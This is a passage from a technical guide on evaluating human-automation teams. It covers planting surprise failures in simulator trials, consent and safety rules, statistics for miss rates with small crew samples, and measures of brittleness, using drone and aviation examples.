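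Sometimes an experimenter plays the automation, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. Johnson and colleagues used it with 30 teams. In each team, two participants acted as navigator and photographer for a drone and believed that its pilot was a computer program, but the pilot was an experimenter in another room who typed messages from a script. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, which reports on an experiment with the same arrangement, the hidden pilot also used a restricted vocabulary to sound like a computer.

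The hidden pilot can fail on cue in ways that developers would struggle to produce with real software. In a simulated hijacking, the pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course. The team had ten minutes to notice and alert an intelligence contact. Most of the other failures lasted seven minutes. Johnson and colleagues set these times through rehearsals, so that teams would probably encounter every failure and no two failures would overlap. The first of the five missions contained no failures.

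The method suits early research better than a decision to buy a particular product. The script contains only failures the researchers thought of, and a person may give hints without meaning to, for instance by hesitating before a false message. When the real software exists, testers should use it and corrupt its inputs.

### A believable cause

Crews behave realistically only while the flight feels real. ATA's *Line Operational Simulations* (1994), a guide to writing simulator flights by a US airline industry working group, warns against a string of small faults. A problem before engine start, another during the start and a third while taxiing soon remind a crew that the flight is scripted. The guide suggests drawing events from incident reports, including those in NASA's confidential database, and from sections of the flight manual that pilots often misunderstand.

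In the guide's sample scenario, much of the trouble comes from a winter departure. The crew has to deal with de-icing, slippery taxiways and perhaps an anti-ice valve that fails to open. The writers surround each main event, which the guide calls the trigger, with distracters that draw the crew's attention elsewhere and supporting events that develop the situation. In an evaluation, if a radio call always comes just before the failure, crews may learn to treat the call as a warning, so the same call should also occur in nominal runs.

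A script also has to cover decisions that its writers did not expect. If the crew diverts to another airport, the controller needs frequencies and weather for that airport. ATA advises flying each scenario with at least two different crews before using it. Two crews are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are usually enough to reveal where the script gives the controller no response.

### Secrecy, consent and live safety

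An event no longer surprises crews who have heard about it from earlier participants. *Rapidly reconfigurable event-set based line operational evaluation scenarios* (Bowers, Jentsch and Baker, 1997) describes this problem in airline testing. Scenarios were expensive to write, so airlines had few of them, and some may have leaked among the crews. The paper proposes making scenarios quick to reconfigure. In a military trial, the testers could change which aircraft fails, where and when, while keeping the difficulty the same. They could also test crews from one unit on the same day and ask them not to discuss the trial. Afterwards, they should compare early crews with late ones. If six of the first ten crews missed the event and only one of the last ten did, the later crews had probably heard about it.

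Participants cannot consent in detail to an event they mustn't know about, but they can agree to general terms. The consent form can state that the trial may include unannounced problems, that the testers will withhold some information until the end, and that anyone may stop at any time. Johnson and colleagues, who misled participants about who was flying the drone, had approval from an ethics board, obtained consent from each participant and held a debriefing after the last mission. In a military unit, volunteers may also need assurance that the commander who writes their performance reports won't find out if they miss a failure.

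Testers should begin the debriefing with open questions about what happened, before they reveal the event, because people who have just been told about it tend to remember having suspected it. They should then explain the deception and tell participants who missed the failure that the trial was testing the whole system. If testers are worried about leaks, they can postpone the technical details until the last crew has finished, but no participant should go home believing they nearly caused a real accident.

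The taxi and drone experiments took place in simulators, where a collision can't hurt anyone. In a live trial, the planted event must never remove the last protection against a real accident. The safest arrangement is to corrupt only the data the crew sees, while a safety pilot watches the true data and can take over. Everyone also needs a code phrase meaning "this is real", because a crew that suspects a test may dismiss a real emergency.

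Abort rules need numbers that the testers fix beforehand. Suppose a live drone flies at 30 metres per second straight towards the edge of the test range. The safety pilot needs four seconds to decide, and the command takes two seconds to reach the drone, which then turns away at 30 degrees of bank. The distance it needs is

$$30 \times (4 + 2) + \frac{30^2}{9.81 \times \tan 30^\circ} \approx 180 + 159 = 339 \text{ metres}$$

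To allow for wind, the testers might abort at 500 metres. If the safety pilot aborts the run and takes over after 70 seconds, the testers know only that the crew had not responded by then. The crew might have responded later, so testers should not count the run as an ordinary miss.

### The US Navy's event-based approach

Military trainers had worked out much of this craft by the 1990s. In *Establishing a Learning Environment for JSIMS*, written at a US Navy training centre, Oser, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues proposed the event-based approach to training for a large joint task force simulator. The designers start from learning objectives and create "trigger events" that give trainees a chance to show each skill. They decide how to measure performance at each event, and only then write the scenario around the events. After the exercise, the trainers base their feedback on those measures. In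 *Developing an unmanned aerial system training*, Keebler, Dietz and colleagues later proposed the same approach for crews of uncrewed aircraft, citing the aircraft's high accident rate.

Like Foyle and Hooey, the Navy researchers choose the events before the story and tie each one to a measure. They reject free play because it leaves to chance whether a critical situation comes up. They also insist that events be believable and that controllers steer the exercise without restricting the trainees' decisions. For example, if a commander moves the ships away from the planned attack, the controllers may have to move the attack.

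The two methods differ on repetition. Oser and colleagues want several events for each objective, at different points and levels of difficulty, to build a profile of the team's performance. That suits training, but in a test each event can affect how participants respond to the next, which is why Foyle and Hooey need to rate how disruptive events are and the Navy approach has no such rating.

Testers can still borrow much from the approach, including the library of reusable events and the practice of measuring process as well as outcome, since a crew may reach the right decision by luck. Oser and colleagues report that the approach has produced sound measures and better performance in ships' combat information centres, aircrews and teams from several services. Each of the three studies they cite had at least one of them as an author, and all three concerned training, so they only indirectly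 support using the approach in evaluation.

### An invented example: four aircraft and one old position

In a hypothetical trial, a crew of two supervises four uncrewed aircraft searching a valley for vehicles. New software shows all four aircraft on one map, and the army wants to know whether crews will notice when the map is wrong.

A focus group of operators, technicians and software engineers first lists problems in each of the four classes. Headquarters might suddenly close part of the airspace, a controller might read out a wrong grid reference, the data link might lose position messages while still carrying video, or the map might swap two labels. The group rates the loss of position messages as most critical because helicopters use the same valley. Bench tests confirm that when these messages are lost, the map keeps showing the aircraft's last position and gives no alert.

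A crew may miss the failure out of complacency, accepting the symbol because it has always been right, or because it is too busy with the other three aircraft to check. A warning beside old positions might cure complacency, but overload might require fewer aircraft per crew, so the testers try to separate the two causes. They stop the messages during a quiet spell for half the crews, and just after another aircraft has found a convoy for the other half. If the crews in the quiet version miss the failure about as often as the others, overload is probably not the main cause.

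How disruptive the event is depends on whether the crew notices it. A crew that does will probably check every position from then on and trust the map less. The testers can't know in advance whether a crew will notice, so they rate the event as highly disruptive and place it in each crew's last run, after a series of nominal ones. In training, the crews learn to read the time stamp that the map shows for each position, but nobody tells them that the link can lose position messages while still carrying video.

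In the final run, aircraft 3 flies north at 30 metres per second towards a road across the valley. Its position messages stop when it is 1,500 metres south of the road, and it crosses the road 50 seconds later. Two minutes after the messages stop, a tester playing the air controller calls to say that helicopters will soon pass north of the road and asks whether all four aircraft are south of it. The map shows that they are, but aircraft 3 is $30 \times 120 = 3{,}600$ metres from its symbol and 2,100 metres beyond the road. The crew could tell that the symbol is out of date from the time stamp, from the symbol standing still while the others move, or from the video, which has shown the road passing underneath.

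The controller asks the same question in every nominal run, so the call doesn't alert the crew to the event. Those runs also show how each crew normally answers, for instance whether anyone checks the time stamps or the video before replying. The controller acknowledges any reply and half a minute later announces that the helicopters have been delayed. As with the corrected taxi clearance, the event ends without a crash or a reprimand.

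The software cuts the messages only if aircraft 3 is flying north towards the road and nobody has sent it a command in the past 30 seconds. If the crew has just redirected it, the software waits for the next northbound leg. If no such leg comes before the run ends, the testers record that the event did not occur, and count neither a success nor a miss.

The testers rehearse with two crews who will not take part in the trial. If both crews answer correctly only because the video happened to show a road sign at the moment of the call, the testers move the call by 20 seconds and rehearse again. For a live version, they would block the position messages only on the crew's map, give a safety pilot the true positions, and keep the helicopters imaginary.

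## How many surprises one trial can carry

The testers in the valley trial stop the position messages once for each crew, in its last run. If 16 crews each fly 20 runs, the trial produces 16 runs with the failure and 304 in which the map worked. Simulator time is expensive, so the testers may want to plant more failures and learn more from each crew. Foyle and Hooey describe two opposite philosophies among engineers they met. One permits an off-nominal event only in the last run, and the other puts one in nearly every run.

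Keeping the event for the last run protects the nominal data, because nothing unusual has happened before then. It also gives participants no reason to expect trouble. Wickens and Long used this plan in 1995 to test whether pilots would notice an aircraft on the runway after a series of landings on a clear one. But each participant then supplies only one result, and the testers learn nothing about how operators cope with the smaller problems that come up every week. By the last run, participants are also at their most practised and probably their most tired. Testers shouldn't announce which run is the last, because participants who have heard that it contains a trick will expect one.

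If an engineer plants an event in every run, twelve operators flying 20 runs each supply 240 responses to an alert, compared with 12 if each operator sees only one event. Those responses are good evidence of whether operators can read the alert and choose the right action, and of how fast they respond at their best. They don't show how an operator responds after an uneventful hour, because the trial contains no such hour. The testers also have no nominal runs for comparison.

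### Three blocks of runs

Foyle and Hooey's compromise divides the session into three blocks. Participants begin with training runs. In the main block, about 80 to 90 percent of the runs are nominal, and the rest contain mildly or moderately disruptive events. The session ends with a single run containing a highly disruptive event.

A training run can save time by combining normal procedures with any events that participants need to learn. In the main block, testers keep nominal and off-nominal runs separate so that off-nominal events don't skew the nominal averages.

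Foyle and Hooey put two events into one off-nominal run to save time in the main block, with the milder event first. If a crew brakes hard for a crossing aircraft and then receives a contradictory clearance, the pilots may still be tense and read the clearance with unusual care. A contradictory clearance that comes first and is soon corrected by the controller is unlikely to change how they brake.

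If a session has 20 runs after training, these proportions leave room for two to four off-nominal runs, including the last. A session for the drone crew might look like this:

| Run | Planted events | Disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | None | |
| 7 | Headquarters moves the search area; later the video freezes for 20 seconds | Low, then moderate |
| 8–13 | None | |
| 14 | A controller gives a wrong grid reference and corrects it; later another aircraft enters the search area | Low, then moderate |
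| 15–19 | None | |
| 20 | The software silently stops marking vehicles | High |

The crew meets five planted events, and 17 of its 20 runs (85 percent) are nominal. The testers should vary the positions of the two middle runs between crews, so that one crew can't tell another when to expect the events. If the runs are long, the testers may have to plan fewer than 20. In the taxi experiment by Foyle and colleagues, a run took about six minutes, and 30 runs, including training, filled a day. Twenty half-hour drone missions would take ten hours of flying.

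The figure of 80 to 90 percent nominal runs is a rule of thumb. Foyle and Hooey cite no experiment that compared different proportions, and they expect the right one to depend on the type and severity of the events. Their own simulations fell short of it. Foyle and colleagues left three of every seven runs out of their nominal averages, so at most 57 percent were nominal. In the O'Hare simulation, Hooey and colleagues had nine nominal runs out of 14, or 64 percent. Even one event in ten six-minute runs amounts to one an hour, whereas good automation in real operations may fail once a year. A participant in such a session probably uses the equipment fairly normally but no longer believes that nothing can go wrong.

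This creates a problem for tests of silent failures. The event in the last run is highly disruptive, but it isn't a first failure, because the participant has already met milder events. Wickens and colleagues would have counted it as a later event in their pooled analysis. Foyle and Hooey's defence is that participants already know the milder events from ordinary operations. That is reasonable for an amended clearance or a frozen picture, but it would not be if the vehicle-marking software had already failed in run 7.

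### How an average hides the first failure

Testers who plant several events per participant are often tempted to report a single miss rate. Suppose that people miss 50 percent of first failures and 23 percent of later events, as the pooled pilots did outside the window. If each person meets $k$ events, the average miss rate is

$$\frac{0.50 + (k-1) \times 0.23}{k}$$

| Events per person | Average miss rate |
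|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 8 | 26% |

With four events in the trial, the testers would report a miss rate of about 30 percent. If an operator meets the real failure once in a career, the relevant rate is 50 percent. The testers could make the system look safer just by planting more events.

An average can also hide a difference between two designs. If operators with display A miss 70 percent of first failures and 15 percent of later ones, while operators with display B miss 30 and 28 percent, both displays average about 29 percent over four events. Yet display A is much worse for an operator who isn't expecting a failure.

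The overall miss rate of 32 percent in the pooled civil studies mostly reflects later events. Pilots missed 48 percent of first failures and 29 percent of later events, so an average of 32 percent implies that only about one event in six was a first failure. This estimate is rough because some studies did not report enough detail for the researchers to classify every event.

### What sixteen crews can show

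If testers keep only the result from the first failure each crew encounters, they have one result per crew, so the number of crews limits what they can conclude. Sixteen crews is a realistic number for an expensive simulator. In *An Evaluation of the Taxiway Navigation and Situation Awareness (T-NASA) system*, McCann, Hooey and colleagues (1998) tested NASA's taxi displays with 16 airline crews for 21 runs each.

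Suppose five of 16 crews miss the planted failure, a miss rate of 31 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 59 percent. If the true rate were 11 percent, five or more crews would miss the failure in only 2.5 percent of such trials. If it were 59 percent, five or fewer misses would be equally unlikely. The result shows that misses are not very rare, but the true rate could plausibly be one crew in eight or one in two.

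Textbooks often teach a shortcut based on the normal distribution, which would give an interval of 9 to 54 percent here. The shortcut fails when no crew misses the event, because it gives an interval from zero to zero. NIST, the US standards institute, describes exact intervals for few failures or small samples, which are usual in trials of this kind.

Researchers who run small first trials of medical treatments face the same difficulty when no patient suffers a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the upper limit for that case. If the true rate is $\pi$, the chance that none of $n$ patients is affected is $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a one-sided 95 percent limit of

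$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 16 crews misses the failure, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 17 percent, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure that one crew in six would overlook. For samples larger than 30, the limit is close to $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule but also advises reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. Trials with planted failures need a similar check, because a result of no misses is worth little if the observers counted any pause or puzzled look as a sign that the crew had noticed.

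To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent, testers need 59 crews with no misses. If one crew misses the event, they need 93. Even a system with a true miss rate of only 2 percent would usually fail the 59-crew test, because the chance that all 59 crews notice the event is $0.98^{59} \approx 0.30$. A new military system may have fewer than 59 trained crews in the whole force, and then no single trial can support such a claim.

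Comparing two designs takes still more crews. For two groups with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average of $\bar{p}$, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With miss rates of 50 and 25 percent, $n$ is 58 crews per group, or 116 in all. The constants correspond to the conventional 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, so four out of five such trials would detect the difference. If testers split 16 crews into two groups of eight and apply an exact test, they have about a 9 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size, such as a new display that halves the miss rate.

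Small trials nevertheless work well for routine performance. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues observe in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that eight to ten pilots are often enough for that purpose but too few to establish how pilots respond to off-nominal events. Each pilot supplies more information about routine performance than about the response to a single failure. Foyle and colleagues had only 27 pilots but could detect differences of 2.5 feet or less in how closely the pilots followed the taxiway's centreline, because each pilot's figure averaged many measurements from several runs. Whether a pilot notices a single failure is only one yes-or-no result. Timing the response yields more information, but only from the pilots who respond.

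### Counting crews instead of people

Two pilots in one cockpit provide only one independent result, because if the first officer mentions a wrong turn, the captain knows about it too. The 36 pilots in the O'Hare simulation flew as 18 crews, so they gave 18 results when the head-up display showed the wrong route. Eleven crews left the cleared route, which puts the 95 percent interval for the rate of this error at about 36 to 83 percent.

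If the testers with five misses in 16 two-person crews instead reported ten misses among 32 people, the miss rate would still be 31 percent, but the interval would narrow from 11–59 percent to 16–50 percent without any new data. The person is the right unit only when operators work separately and cannot hear each other.

Crews from the same squadron may also resemble one another. If one instructor taught them all to check the time stamps on the map, a trial with that squadron partly tests the instructor's teaching. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing crews from several units.

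Repeated events need a similar correction, since a watchful crew tends to notice all of them and a careless crew tends to miss several. If $N$ results come from crews that each met $m$ events, and the results within a crew have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Sixteen crews meeting four events each produce 64 results. With a correlation of 0.3, these are worth about 34. The correction deals only with the false precision. The crews are still more alert at the later events than at the first.

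### Getting more from the same crews

Several designs can add events without ruining the surprise if certain assumptions hold. Suppose the testers have 32 crews and want to plant four failures.

| Design | What it produces | What testers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A different failure for each group of eight crews | 8 first results per failure | The groups are alike |
| All four failures for every crew, with the order rotated | 8 first and 24 later results per failure | Each failure alerts crews to the others about equally |
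| One failure a day for four days | 32 first and 96 later results in all | Suspicion fades between days |
| Four failures of very different kinds | 32 first and 96 later results in all | Suspicion stays with one kind of failure |

Giving each group its own failure is the safest choice, because every result comes from an unsuspecting crew. Testers have to assign crews at random, or a group with more experienced operators could make its failure look easy to notice. The drawback is that each group is small. Even if none of a group's eight crews misses the failure, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 percent. Testers can combine all 32 results if the four failures represent the same construct, such as complacency, but the combined figure then averages failures that may differ a great deal.

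Rotating the order of failures gives testers more results from the same number of crews. With failures A, B, C and D, four orders are enough: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each failure comes first in one of them and comes directly after every other failure exactly once. Rotation doesn't suit a highly disruptive failure, because a quarter of the crews would meet it first and carry its effects into the next three.

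Foyle and colleagues rotated displays instead of failures, so each of their 27 pilots met a crossing aircraft three times, once with each display. They balanced the order of the displays, so about nine pilots met their first crossing aircraft with each one. This makes the comparison between displays fair, but two-thirds of the response times behind each average came from pilots who had already met such an aircraft. The average times are therefore probably shorter than they would be for surprised pilots.

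Failures planted on later days of a trial will probably surprise a crew less than the first one, which limits the benefit of spreading them over the week that a military unit may be in the field anyway. Trust in automation does recover after a fault, as it did among the operators of the simulated juice plant, but there is little reason to expect a crew to forget overnight that the testers plant failures. Crews also talk in the evening. Testing one crew for five days produces one true surprise and perhaps four weaker ones, while testing five crews for one day each produces five true surprises. Long trials are worth running mainly because operators come to rely on the automation as they would in service, which makes the one true surprise more realistic.

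Testers can also pool first failures from several trials, as Hooey and colleagues did with the civil studies. If each of four 16-crew trials has five misses, the total is 20 in 64, and the interval narrows to about 20–44 percent. Pooling assumes the trials tested much the same thing. If the four trials had 0, 2, 8 and 10 misses, the total would also be 20 in 64, but the pooled rate of 31 percent would describe none of them. The testers would do better to find out what made the last two trials so much harder.

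Pooling studies doesn't guarantee a large sample either. In the civil studies, pilots missed the highest share of events during departure (50 percent, compared with 20 percent while taxiing), but the departure figure came from a single study with eight pilots. If each pilot met one event, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 84 percent. Armed forces that want to pool their results would have to agree beforehand on standard events and what counts as a miss.

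With any of these designs, testers still need to report first and later events separately. To do so, they only need to record which events each crew met, in what order, and whether the crew noticed them. Another tester can then recalculate the results under different assumptions.

### Whether suspicion spreads

The value of planting different kinds of failure depends on whether one surprise makes people suspicious of everything. The O'Hare simulation helps answer this because its crews met so many events. Before the final run, each crew had received three contradictory clearances and had braked for a crossing aircraft. In the final run, another aircraft crossed in front of them, and this time it was missing from their map. Despite these earlier events, 11 of the 18 crews left the cleared route when the head-up display showed the wrong route at the last turn.

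Most crews evidently still trusted the head-up display after five planted events. They may not have taken the events as signs of an unreliable cockpit, since controllers do amend clearances and the pilots blamed the airport's radar for the incomplete map. Some crews also missed the contradictory clearances. No group met the wrong route as its first event, so the earlier events may have helped some of the seven crews that stayed on course.

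It is easier to show that crews come to suspect another event of the same kind. Hooey and colleagues cite another study in which pilots detected a second intruding aircraft faster than the first. The researchers raise this as a possible objection to their own comparison, because the aircraft missing from the map always came second. Crews still braked later for it, so the measured delay is probably an underestimate. Testers who expect one condition to be worse can deliberately put it second, but this helps only if the result goes the expected way. If the crews had braked sooner with the map, either the map or the earlier encounter could have been the reason.

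The pooled miss rates cannot show how far suspicion spreads from one kind of event to another, because the later events include both repeats and new kinds. Testers could measure this directly by planting an unrelated problem, such as a wrong grid reference, early in the session for half the crews, then giving every crew the same silent failure at the end. If the early problem lowered the miss rate from 50 to 25 percent, they would need those 58 crews per group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Until someone runs such a test, it is prudent to assume that any planted event makes crews somewhat more watchful, and that a failure of the automation under test makes them much more watchful of that automation.

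### A working rule

Testers should plan on one true surprise per participant, or per crew if participants work in crews. It normally belongs in the last run. Earlier runs can include milder events, at most one or two in every ten runs, provided that operators know such events from ordinary service and none is a failure of the automation under test. To test other failures of that automation, testers can add a separate session after the surprise and keep its data out of the nominal averages.

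Analysts should treat the results of every event after the first as coming from alerted operators. A high miss rate among alerted crews is strong evidence against the display, because unsuspecting crews are unlikely to do better, but a low miss rate is only weak evidence in its favour. For a trial with 16 crews, a report might state that five of the 16 missed the first failure (31 percent, with an interval of 11 to 59 percent), and that alerted crews missed 11 of 48 later events (23 percent). The combined figure of 16 misses in 64 events (25 percent) should not be the headline result.

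## Measuring whether the human-machine team is brittle

When 11 of 16 crews notice a silent failure, the testers still don't know whether those 11 crews coped with it. A crew may realise that the map is wrong and blame the wrong aircraft, or find the right cause and take four minutes to do anything about it. Testers therefore divide the response into noticing, diagnosing, acting and recovering, and measure each separately. For the lost position messages in the valley trial, the measures might be these:

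| Stage | Evidence that a crew has reached it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone questions the map or checks it against the video | Share of crews, time since the first visible cue |
| Diagnosing | The crew says that aircraft 3's position is old | Share naming the right cause, time since noticing |
| Acting | The crew warns the controller and turns the aircraft back | Share taking the right action, steps left out |
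| Recovering | Aircraft 3 is south of the road and the search is running normally | Time until performance returns to its nominal range, largest error before then |

In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, a report for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome, so that testers can see where a response broke down. They point out that the outcome alone can mislead, because a pilot can understand the situation and still do the wrong thing, for instance by misreading the rules of engagement, or can do the right thing with a completely mistaken picture of it.

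Diagnosis is the hardest stage to observe because it happens in people's heads. In one standard technique, testers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask participants what they remember. This works for measuring routine awareness, but a question about the affected aircraft would give the planted event away. It is safer if a tester playing the commander asks for the crew's assessment at the same points in every run, and testers debrief the crew as soon as the run ends.

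People's ratings of their own awareness are a poor measure of it. Roth and colleagues cite a review by the engineer Mica Endsley, who concluded that such ratings mostly measure confidence, and a crew that has missed a failure may still feel confident. Experienced observers can do better. In SUMIT, an Army research programme, they saw participants overlook targets in a sensor's view and a chat message about an asset under fire. Neither the self-ratings nor the questions put to participants during the runs had detected these lapses.

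Only crews that pass the earlier stages count toward the rates for later ones, so testers should also give each rate as a share of all crews. Suppose that 16 of 20 crews notice a failure with display A, and 8 of those 16 diagnose it correctly. With display B, 8 of 20 notice it, and 6 of those 8 diagnose it correctly. More crews reach the right diagnosis with display A (40 percent of all crews against 30), although display B has the higher rate among crews that noticed the failure (75 percent against 50). The few crews that noticed it with display B were probably the sharpest ones, which may explain the higher rate.

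### Crews that never notice

A crew that never notices the event has no detection time, so many analysts leave that crew out of the average, which makes a bad display look good. In the following invented trial, ten crews use each display, and the testers watch for two minutes after the first visible cue.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection times (seconds) | 10, 14, 16, 20 | 12, 15, 18, 22, 25, 30, 38, 50, 60 |
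| Crews that never noticed | 6 | 1 |
| Average for crews that noticed | 15 s | 30 s |
| Average time unaware in the first 120 s | 78 s | 39 s |
| Median for all ten crews | over 120 s | 27.5 s |

By the usual average, crews detect the failure twice as fast with display A, though most of them don't detect it at all. The fourth row counts every crew. A crew that never noticed was unaware for the full 120 seconds, so it contributes 120:

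$$\text{average time unaware} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(t_i, 120)$$

The result depends on the length of the window, so testers should set the window before the trial, preferably so that it ends when the failure would do harm. They shouldn't describe the 78 seconds as a detection time, because nobody knows when, or whether, the other six crews would have noticed. The median avoids this problem as long as at least half the crews notice. Testers should report the miss rate with either figure.

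Runs that end early need different treatment. Suppose that four of ten crews in a live trial notice within 70 seconds, at which point the safety pilot takes over from two others. Of the four crews still flying unaware, one notices at 90 seconds and three never do. If the testers count the two interrupted runs as misses, the miss rate is 50 percent, and if they drop them it is 38 percent. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use for patients who leave a study, takes from each run only what it revealed. Six of ten crews were unaware at 70 seconds, and three of the four that carried on stayed unaware:

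$$\frac{6}{10} \times \frac{3}{4} = 0.45$$

The method assumes that the interrupted crews would have done about as well as those that flew on. If the safety pilot steps in when a run is going badly, that assumption is doubtful and 45 percent is probably too low.

### The shape of the curve

Each of these measures describes the response to one event at one level of difficulty. Brittleness is a property of the curve that plots the joint system's performance against difficulty. Suppose testers try three versions of the vehicle-marking software, each with its own crews, in increasingly thick dust. The table gives the percentage of trucks that crew and software find together.

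| Dust | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| 20 | 94 | 95 | 88 |
| 40 | 90 | 95 | 84 |
| 60 | 30 | 94 | 78 |
| 80 | 10 | 92 | 70 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 62 |
| Average | 54 | 82 | 79 |
| Steepest drop | 60 | 72 | 8 |

Version B is more robust than version A, because it tolerates twice as much dust before performance suffers. It is also more brittle, because its performance then drops further. The average across dust levels would favour version B, and a trial that stopped at 80 would make it look nearly perfect. The steepest drop between neighbouring levels is a crude measure of brittleness, but it identifies version B as the worse of the two.

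Version C's crews might do well in thick dust because they stop relying on the marks, fly lower, and ask a second aircraft to cover the ground they can no longer search in time. The engineer David Woods calls this capacity to adapt graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines it as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprising events challenge its boundaries, and treats it as the opposite of brittleness. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, written for military readers by the Naval Postgraduate School's Energy Academic Group, explains that robust systems continue to function as intended, while extensible ones stretch their function to support new needs.

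A gentle slope doesn't prove graceful extensibility, though. Whoever set the scale had anticipated dust, and version C might just have software that tolerates it well. Woods insists that the events that matter are those that fall outside the model on which people built the system, whatever their probability. To test for extensibility, testers need an event that isn't on anyone's scale, and they need to record anything new the crew did, such as finding other sources of information, handing over tasks or dropping a less important goal. These observations are harder to reduce to a number than the share of trucks found. DARPA's completed *EDGE* programme aimed to build tools for measuring and testing whether an interface lets operators adapt a system in off-nominal situations, which suggests that such tools were lacking.

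Woods's concept of saturation, the point at which a system has used up its capacity to respond, is easier to measure. If each of two operators can manually control one malfunctioning aircraft, the crew handles one or two problems well but fails when a third occurs at the same time. Testers who inject only one failure at a time will never see this. They can get an earlier warning from a small side task, such as acknowledging routine radio calls. If the crew answers in 3 seconds with one problem and in 15 seconds with two, it is close to saturation even though it is still finding every truck.

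Drawing such a curve with true surprises takes many crews. With 16 crews and four levels of difficulty, each point is based on only four first responses, too few to locate a drop with any confidence. In practice, testers will get most of the curve from routine performance, which they can measure many times per crew, and save the surprise for the one or two levels where the curve seems to bend.

### A baseline without the automation

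To tell how much of a drop in performance is due to the automation, testers need to compare the joint system's curve with one from people who do the same job without the automation. In this invented example, the software helps in clear air and light dust but not in thick dust.

| Percentage of trucks found | Clear air | Light dust | Thick dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew with software | 95 | 80 | 35 |
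| Crew alone | 80 | 70 | 60 |

Dust lowers the share of trucks that unaided crews find by only 20 points, so it doesn't fully explain the aided crews' fall from 95 to 35 percent. Without the second row, testers would probably blame dust for the whole fall. If unaided crews had found 20 percent of the trucks in thick dust, the aided crews' 35 percent would have meant that the software was still worth having.

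When the joint system does worse than the person alone, the ability to do better was there and the automation got in its way. The crews may have stopped searching the picture, or false marks may have drawn their eyes to the wrong places, or running the software may have taken up time they needed. The baseline doesn't distinguish between these. Nor does it follow that the army should remove the software. It gains 15 points in clear air and loses 25 in thick dust, so if those were the only two conditions, it would break even when a share $p$ of missions met thick dust:

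$$15(1-p) = 25p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.375$$

If one mission in ten is that dusty, crews find more trucks overall with the software. But that gain may matter little if the trucks they miss in the dust are the ones carrying missiles. Hiding the marks when the dust gets thick might be a better remedy.

The unaided crews must be good at working without the automation, or the comparison will make it look better than it is. Operators who have used the software for a year may have lost the habit of searching by eye. Sometimes an unaided baseline is impossible, because two people can't steer four aircraft by hand. The fairest comparison is then with the equipment the unit uses now. The pilots who could only sketch routes in the flight-planning experiment were a baseline of this kind.

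Testers may not be able to save money by measuring the people and the software separately and assuming that the team will perform somewhere in between. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) modelled a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the roads ahead. A simulated person or an AI judged whether each road was clear and chose the route. Several ways of dividing this work between them were compared with human-only and AI-only versions, and the results of the combined systems did not fall neatly between the two. Enlarging the map, with the same density of mines, also changed how some arrangements compared with others. The simulated people followed programmed rules, one of which made them more "paranoid" after each road classified as clear. The model therefore shows that such results are possible, but it is weak evidence of how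 often real soldiers would produce them.

### Decision-centred testing and Joint Activity Testing

Researchers have proposed at least two methods for testing people and decision aids as a unit. The earlier is decision-centred testing, from Scott Potter, James Easter, Robert Rousseau and William Elm. In *Decision-Centered Testing (DCT)* (2005), they argue that tests of software, human performance and usability should be supplemented with tests of how well the person and aid make decisions together. They first identify the "error prone" regions of the joint system, where the pair is likely to decide badly, and then write scenarios and choose measures for those regions. For the drone crew, one such region might be the moment when two similar trucks cross and the operator must decide whether the tracker has followed the right one.

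After first applying the method, Potter and colleagues concluded that it had helped them construct scenarios and measures. This is evidence that the method is workable for planning tests, but not that systems which pass will do better in service. The method resembles that of Foyle and Hooey, who started from the mental habit that might lead people to fail.

Joint Activity Testing, which a laboratory at Ohio State University has developed since 2020, puts more weight on how performance changes as the work gets harder. The testers give people a range of cases, rate how challenging each one is, and plot joint performance against challenge. The university's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots Joint Performance Graphs and lists defence among the intended uses. In it, Morey and Rayo say the method should also help testers extrapolate to situations outside the test set.

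Extrapolation needs the most care. With version B of the vehicle-marking software, the crews' detection rate falls two percentage points between dust levels 60 and 80. A straight line through those results predicts 90 percent at level 100, but the actual rate there is 20 percent. Earlier results can reveal a gradual trend but may show no sign of a sudden collapse. Extrapolation is safer when testers have another sign of trouble, such as slow answers on a side task, or know from component tests where the software fails.

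The largest published application is a civilian medical study. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it the next month in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

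Some cases came with no AI help, as a baseline. Others came with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations marking the relevant data, or with both. Everyone also saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers included cases on which the algorithm performed well, moderately well and badly.

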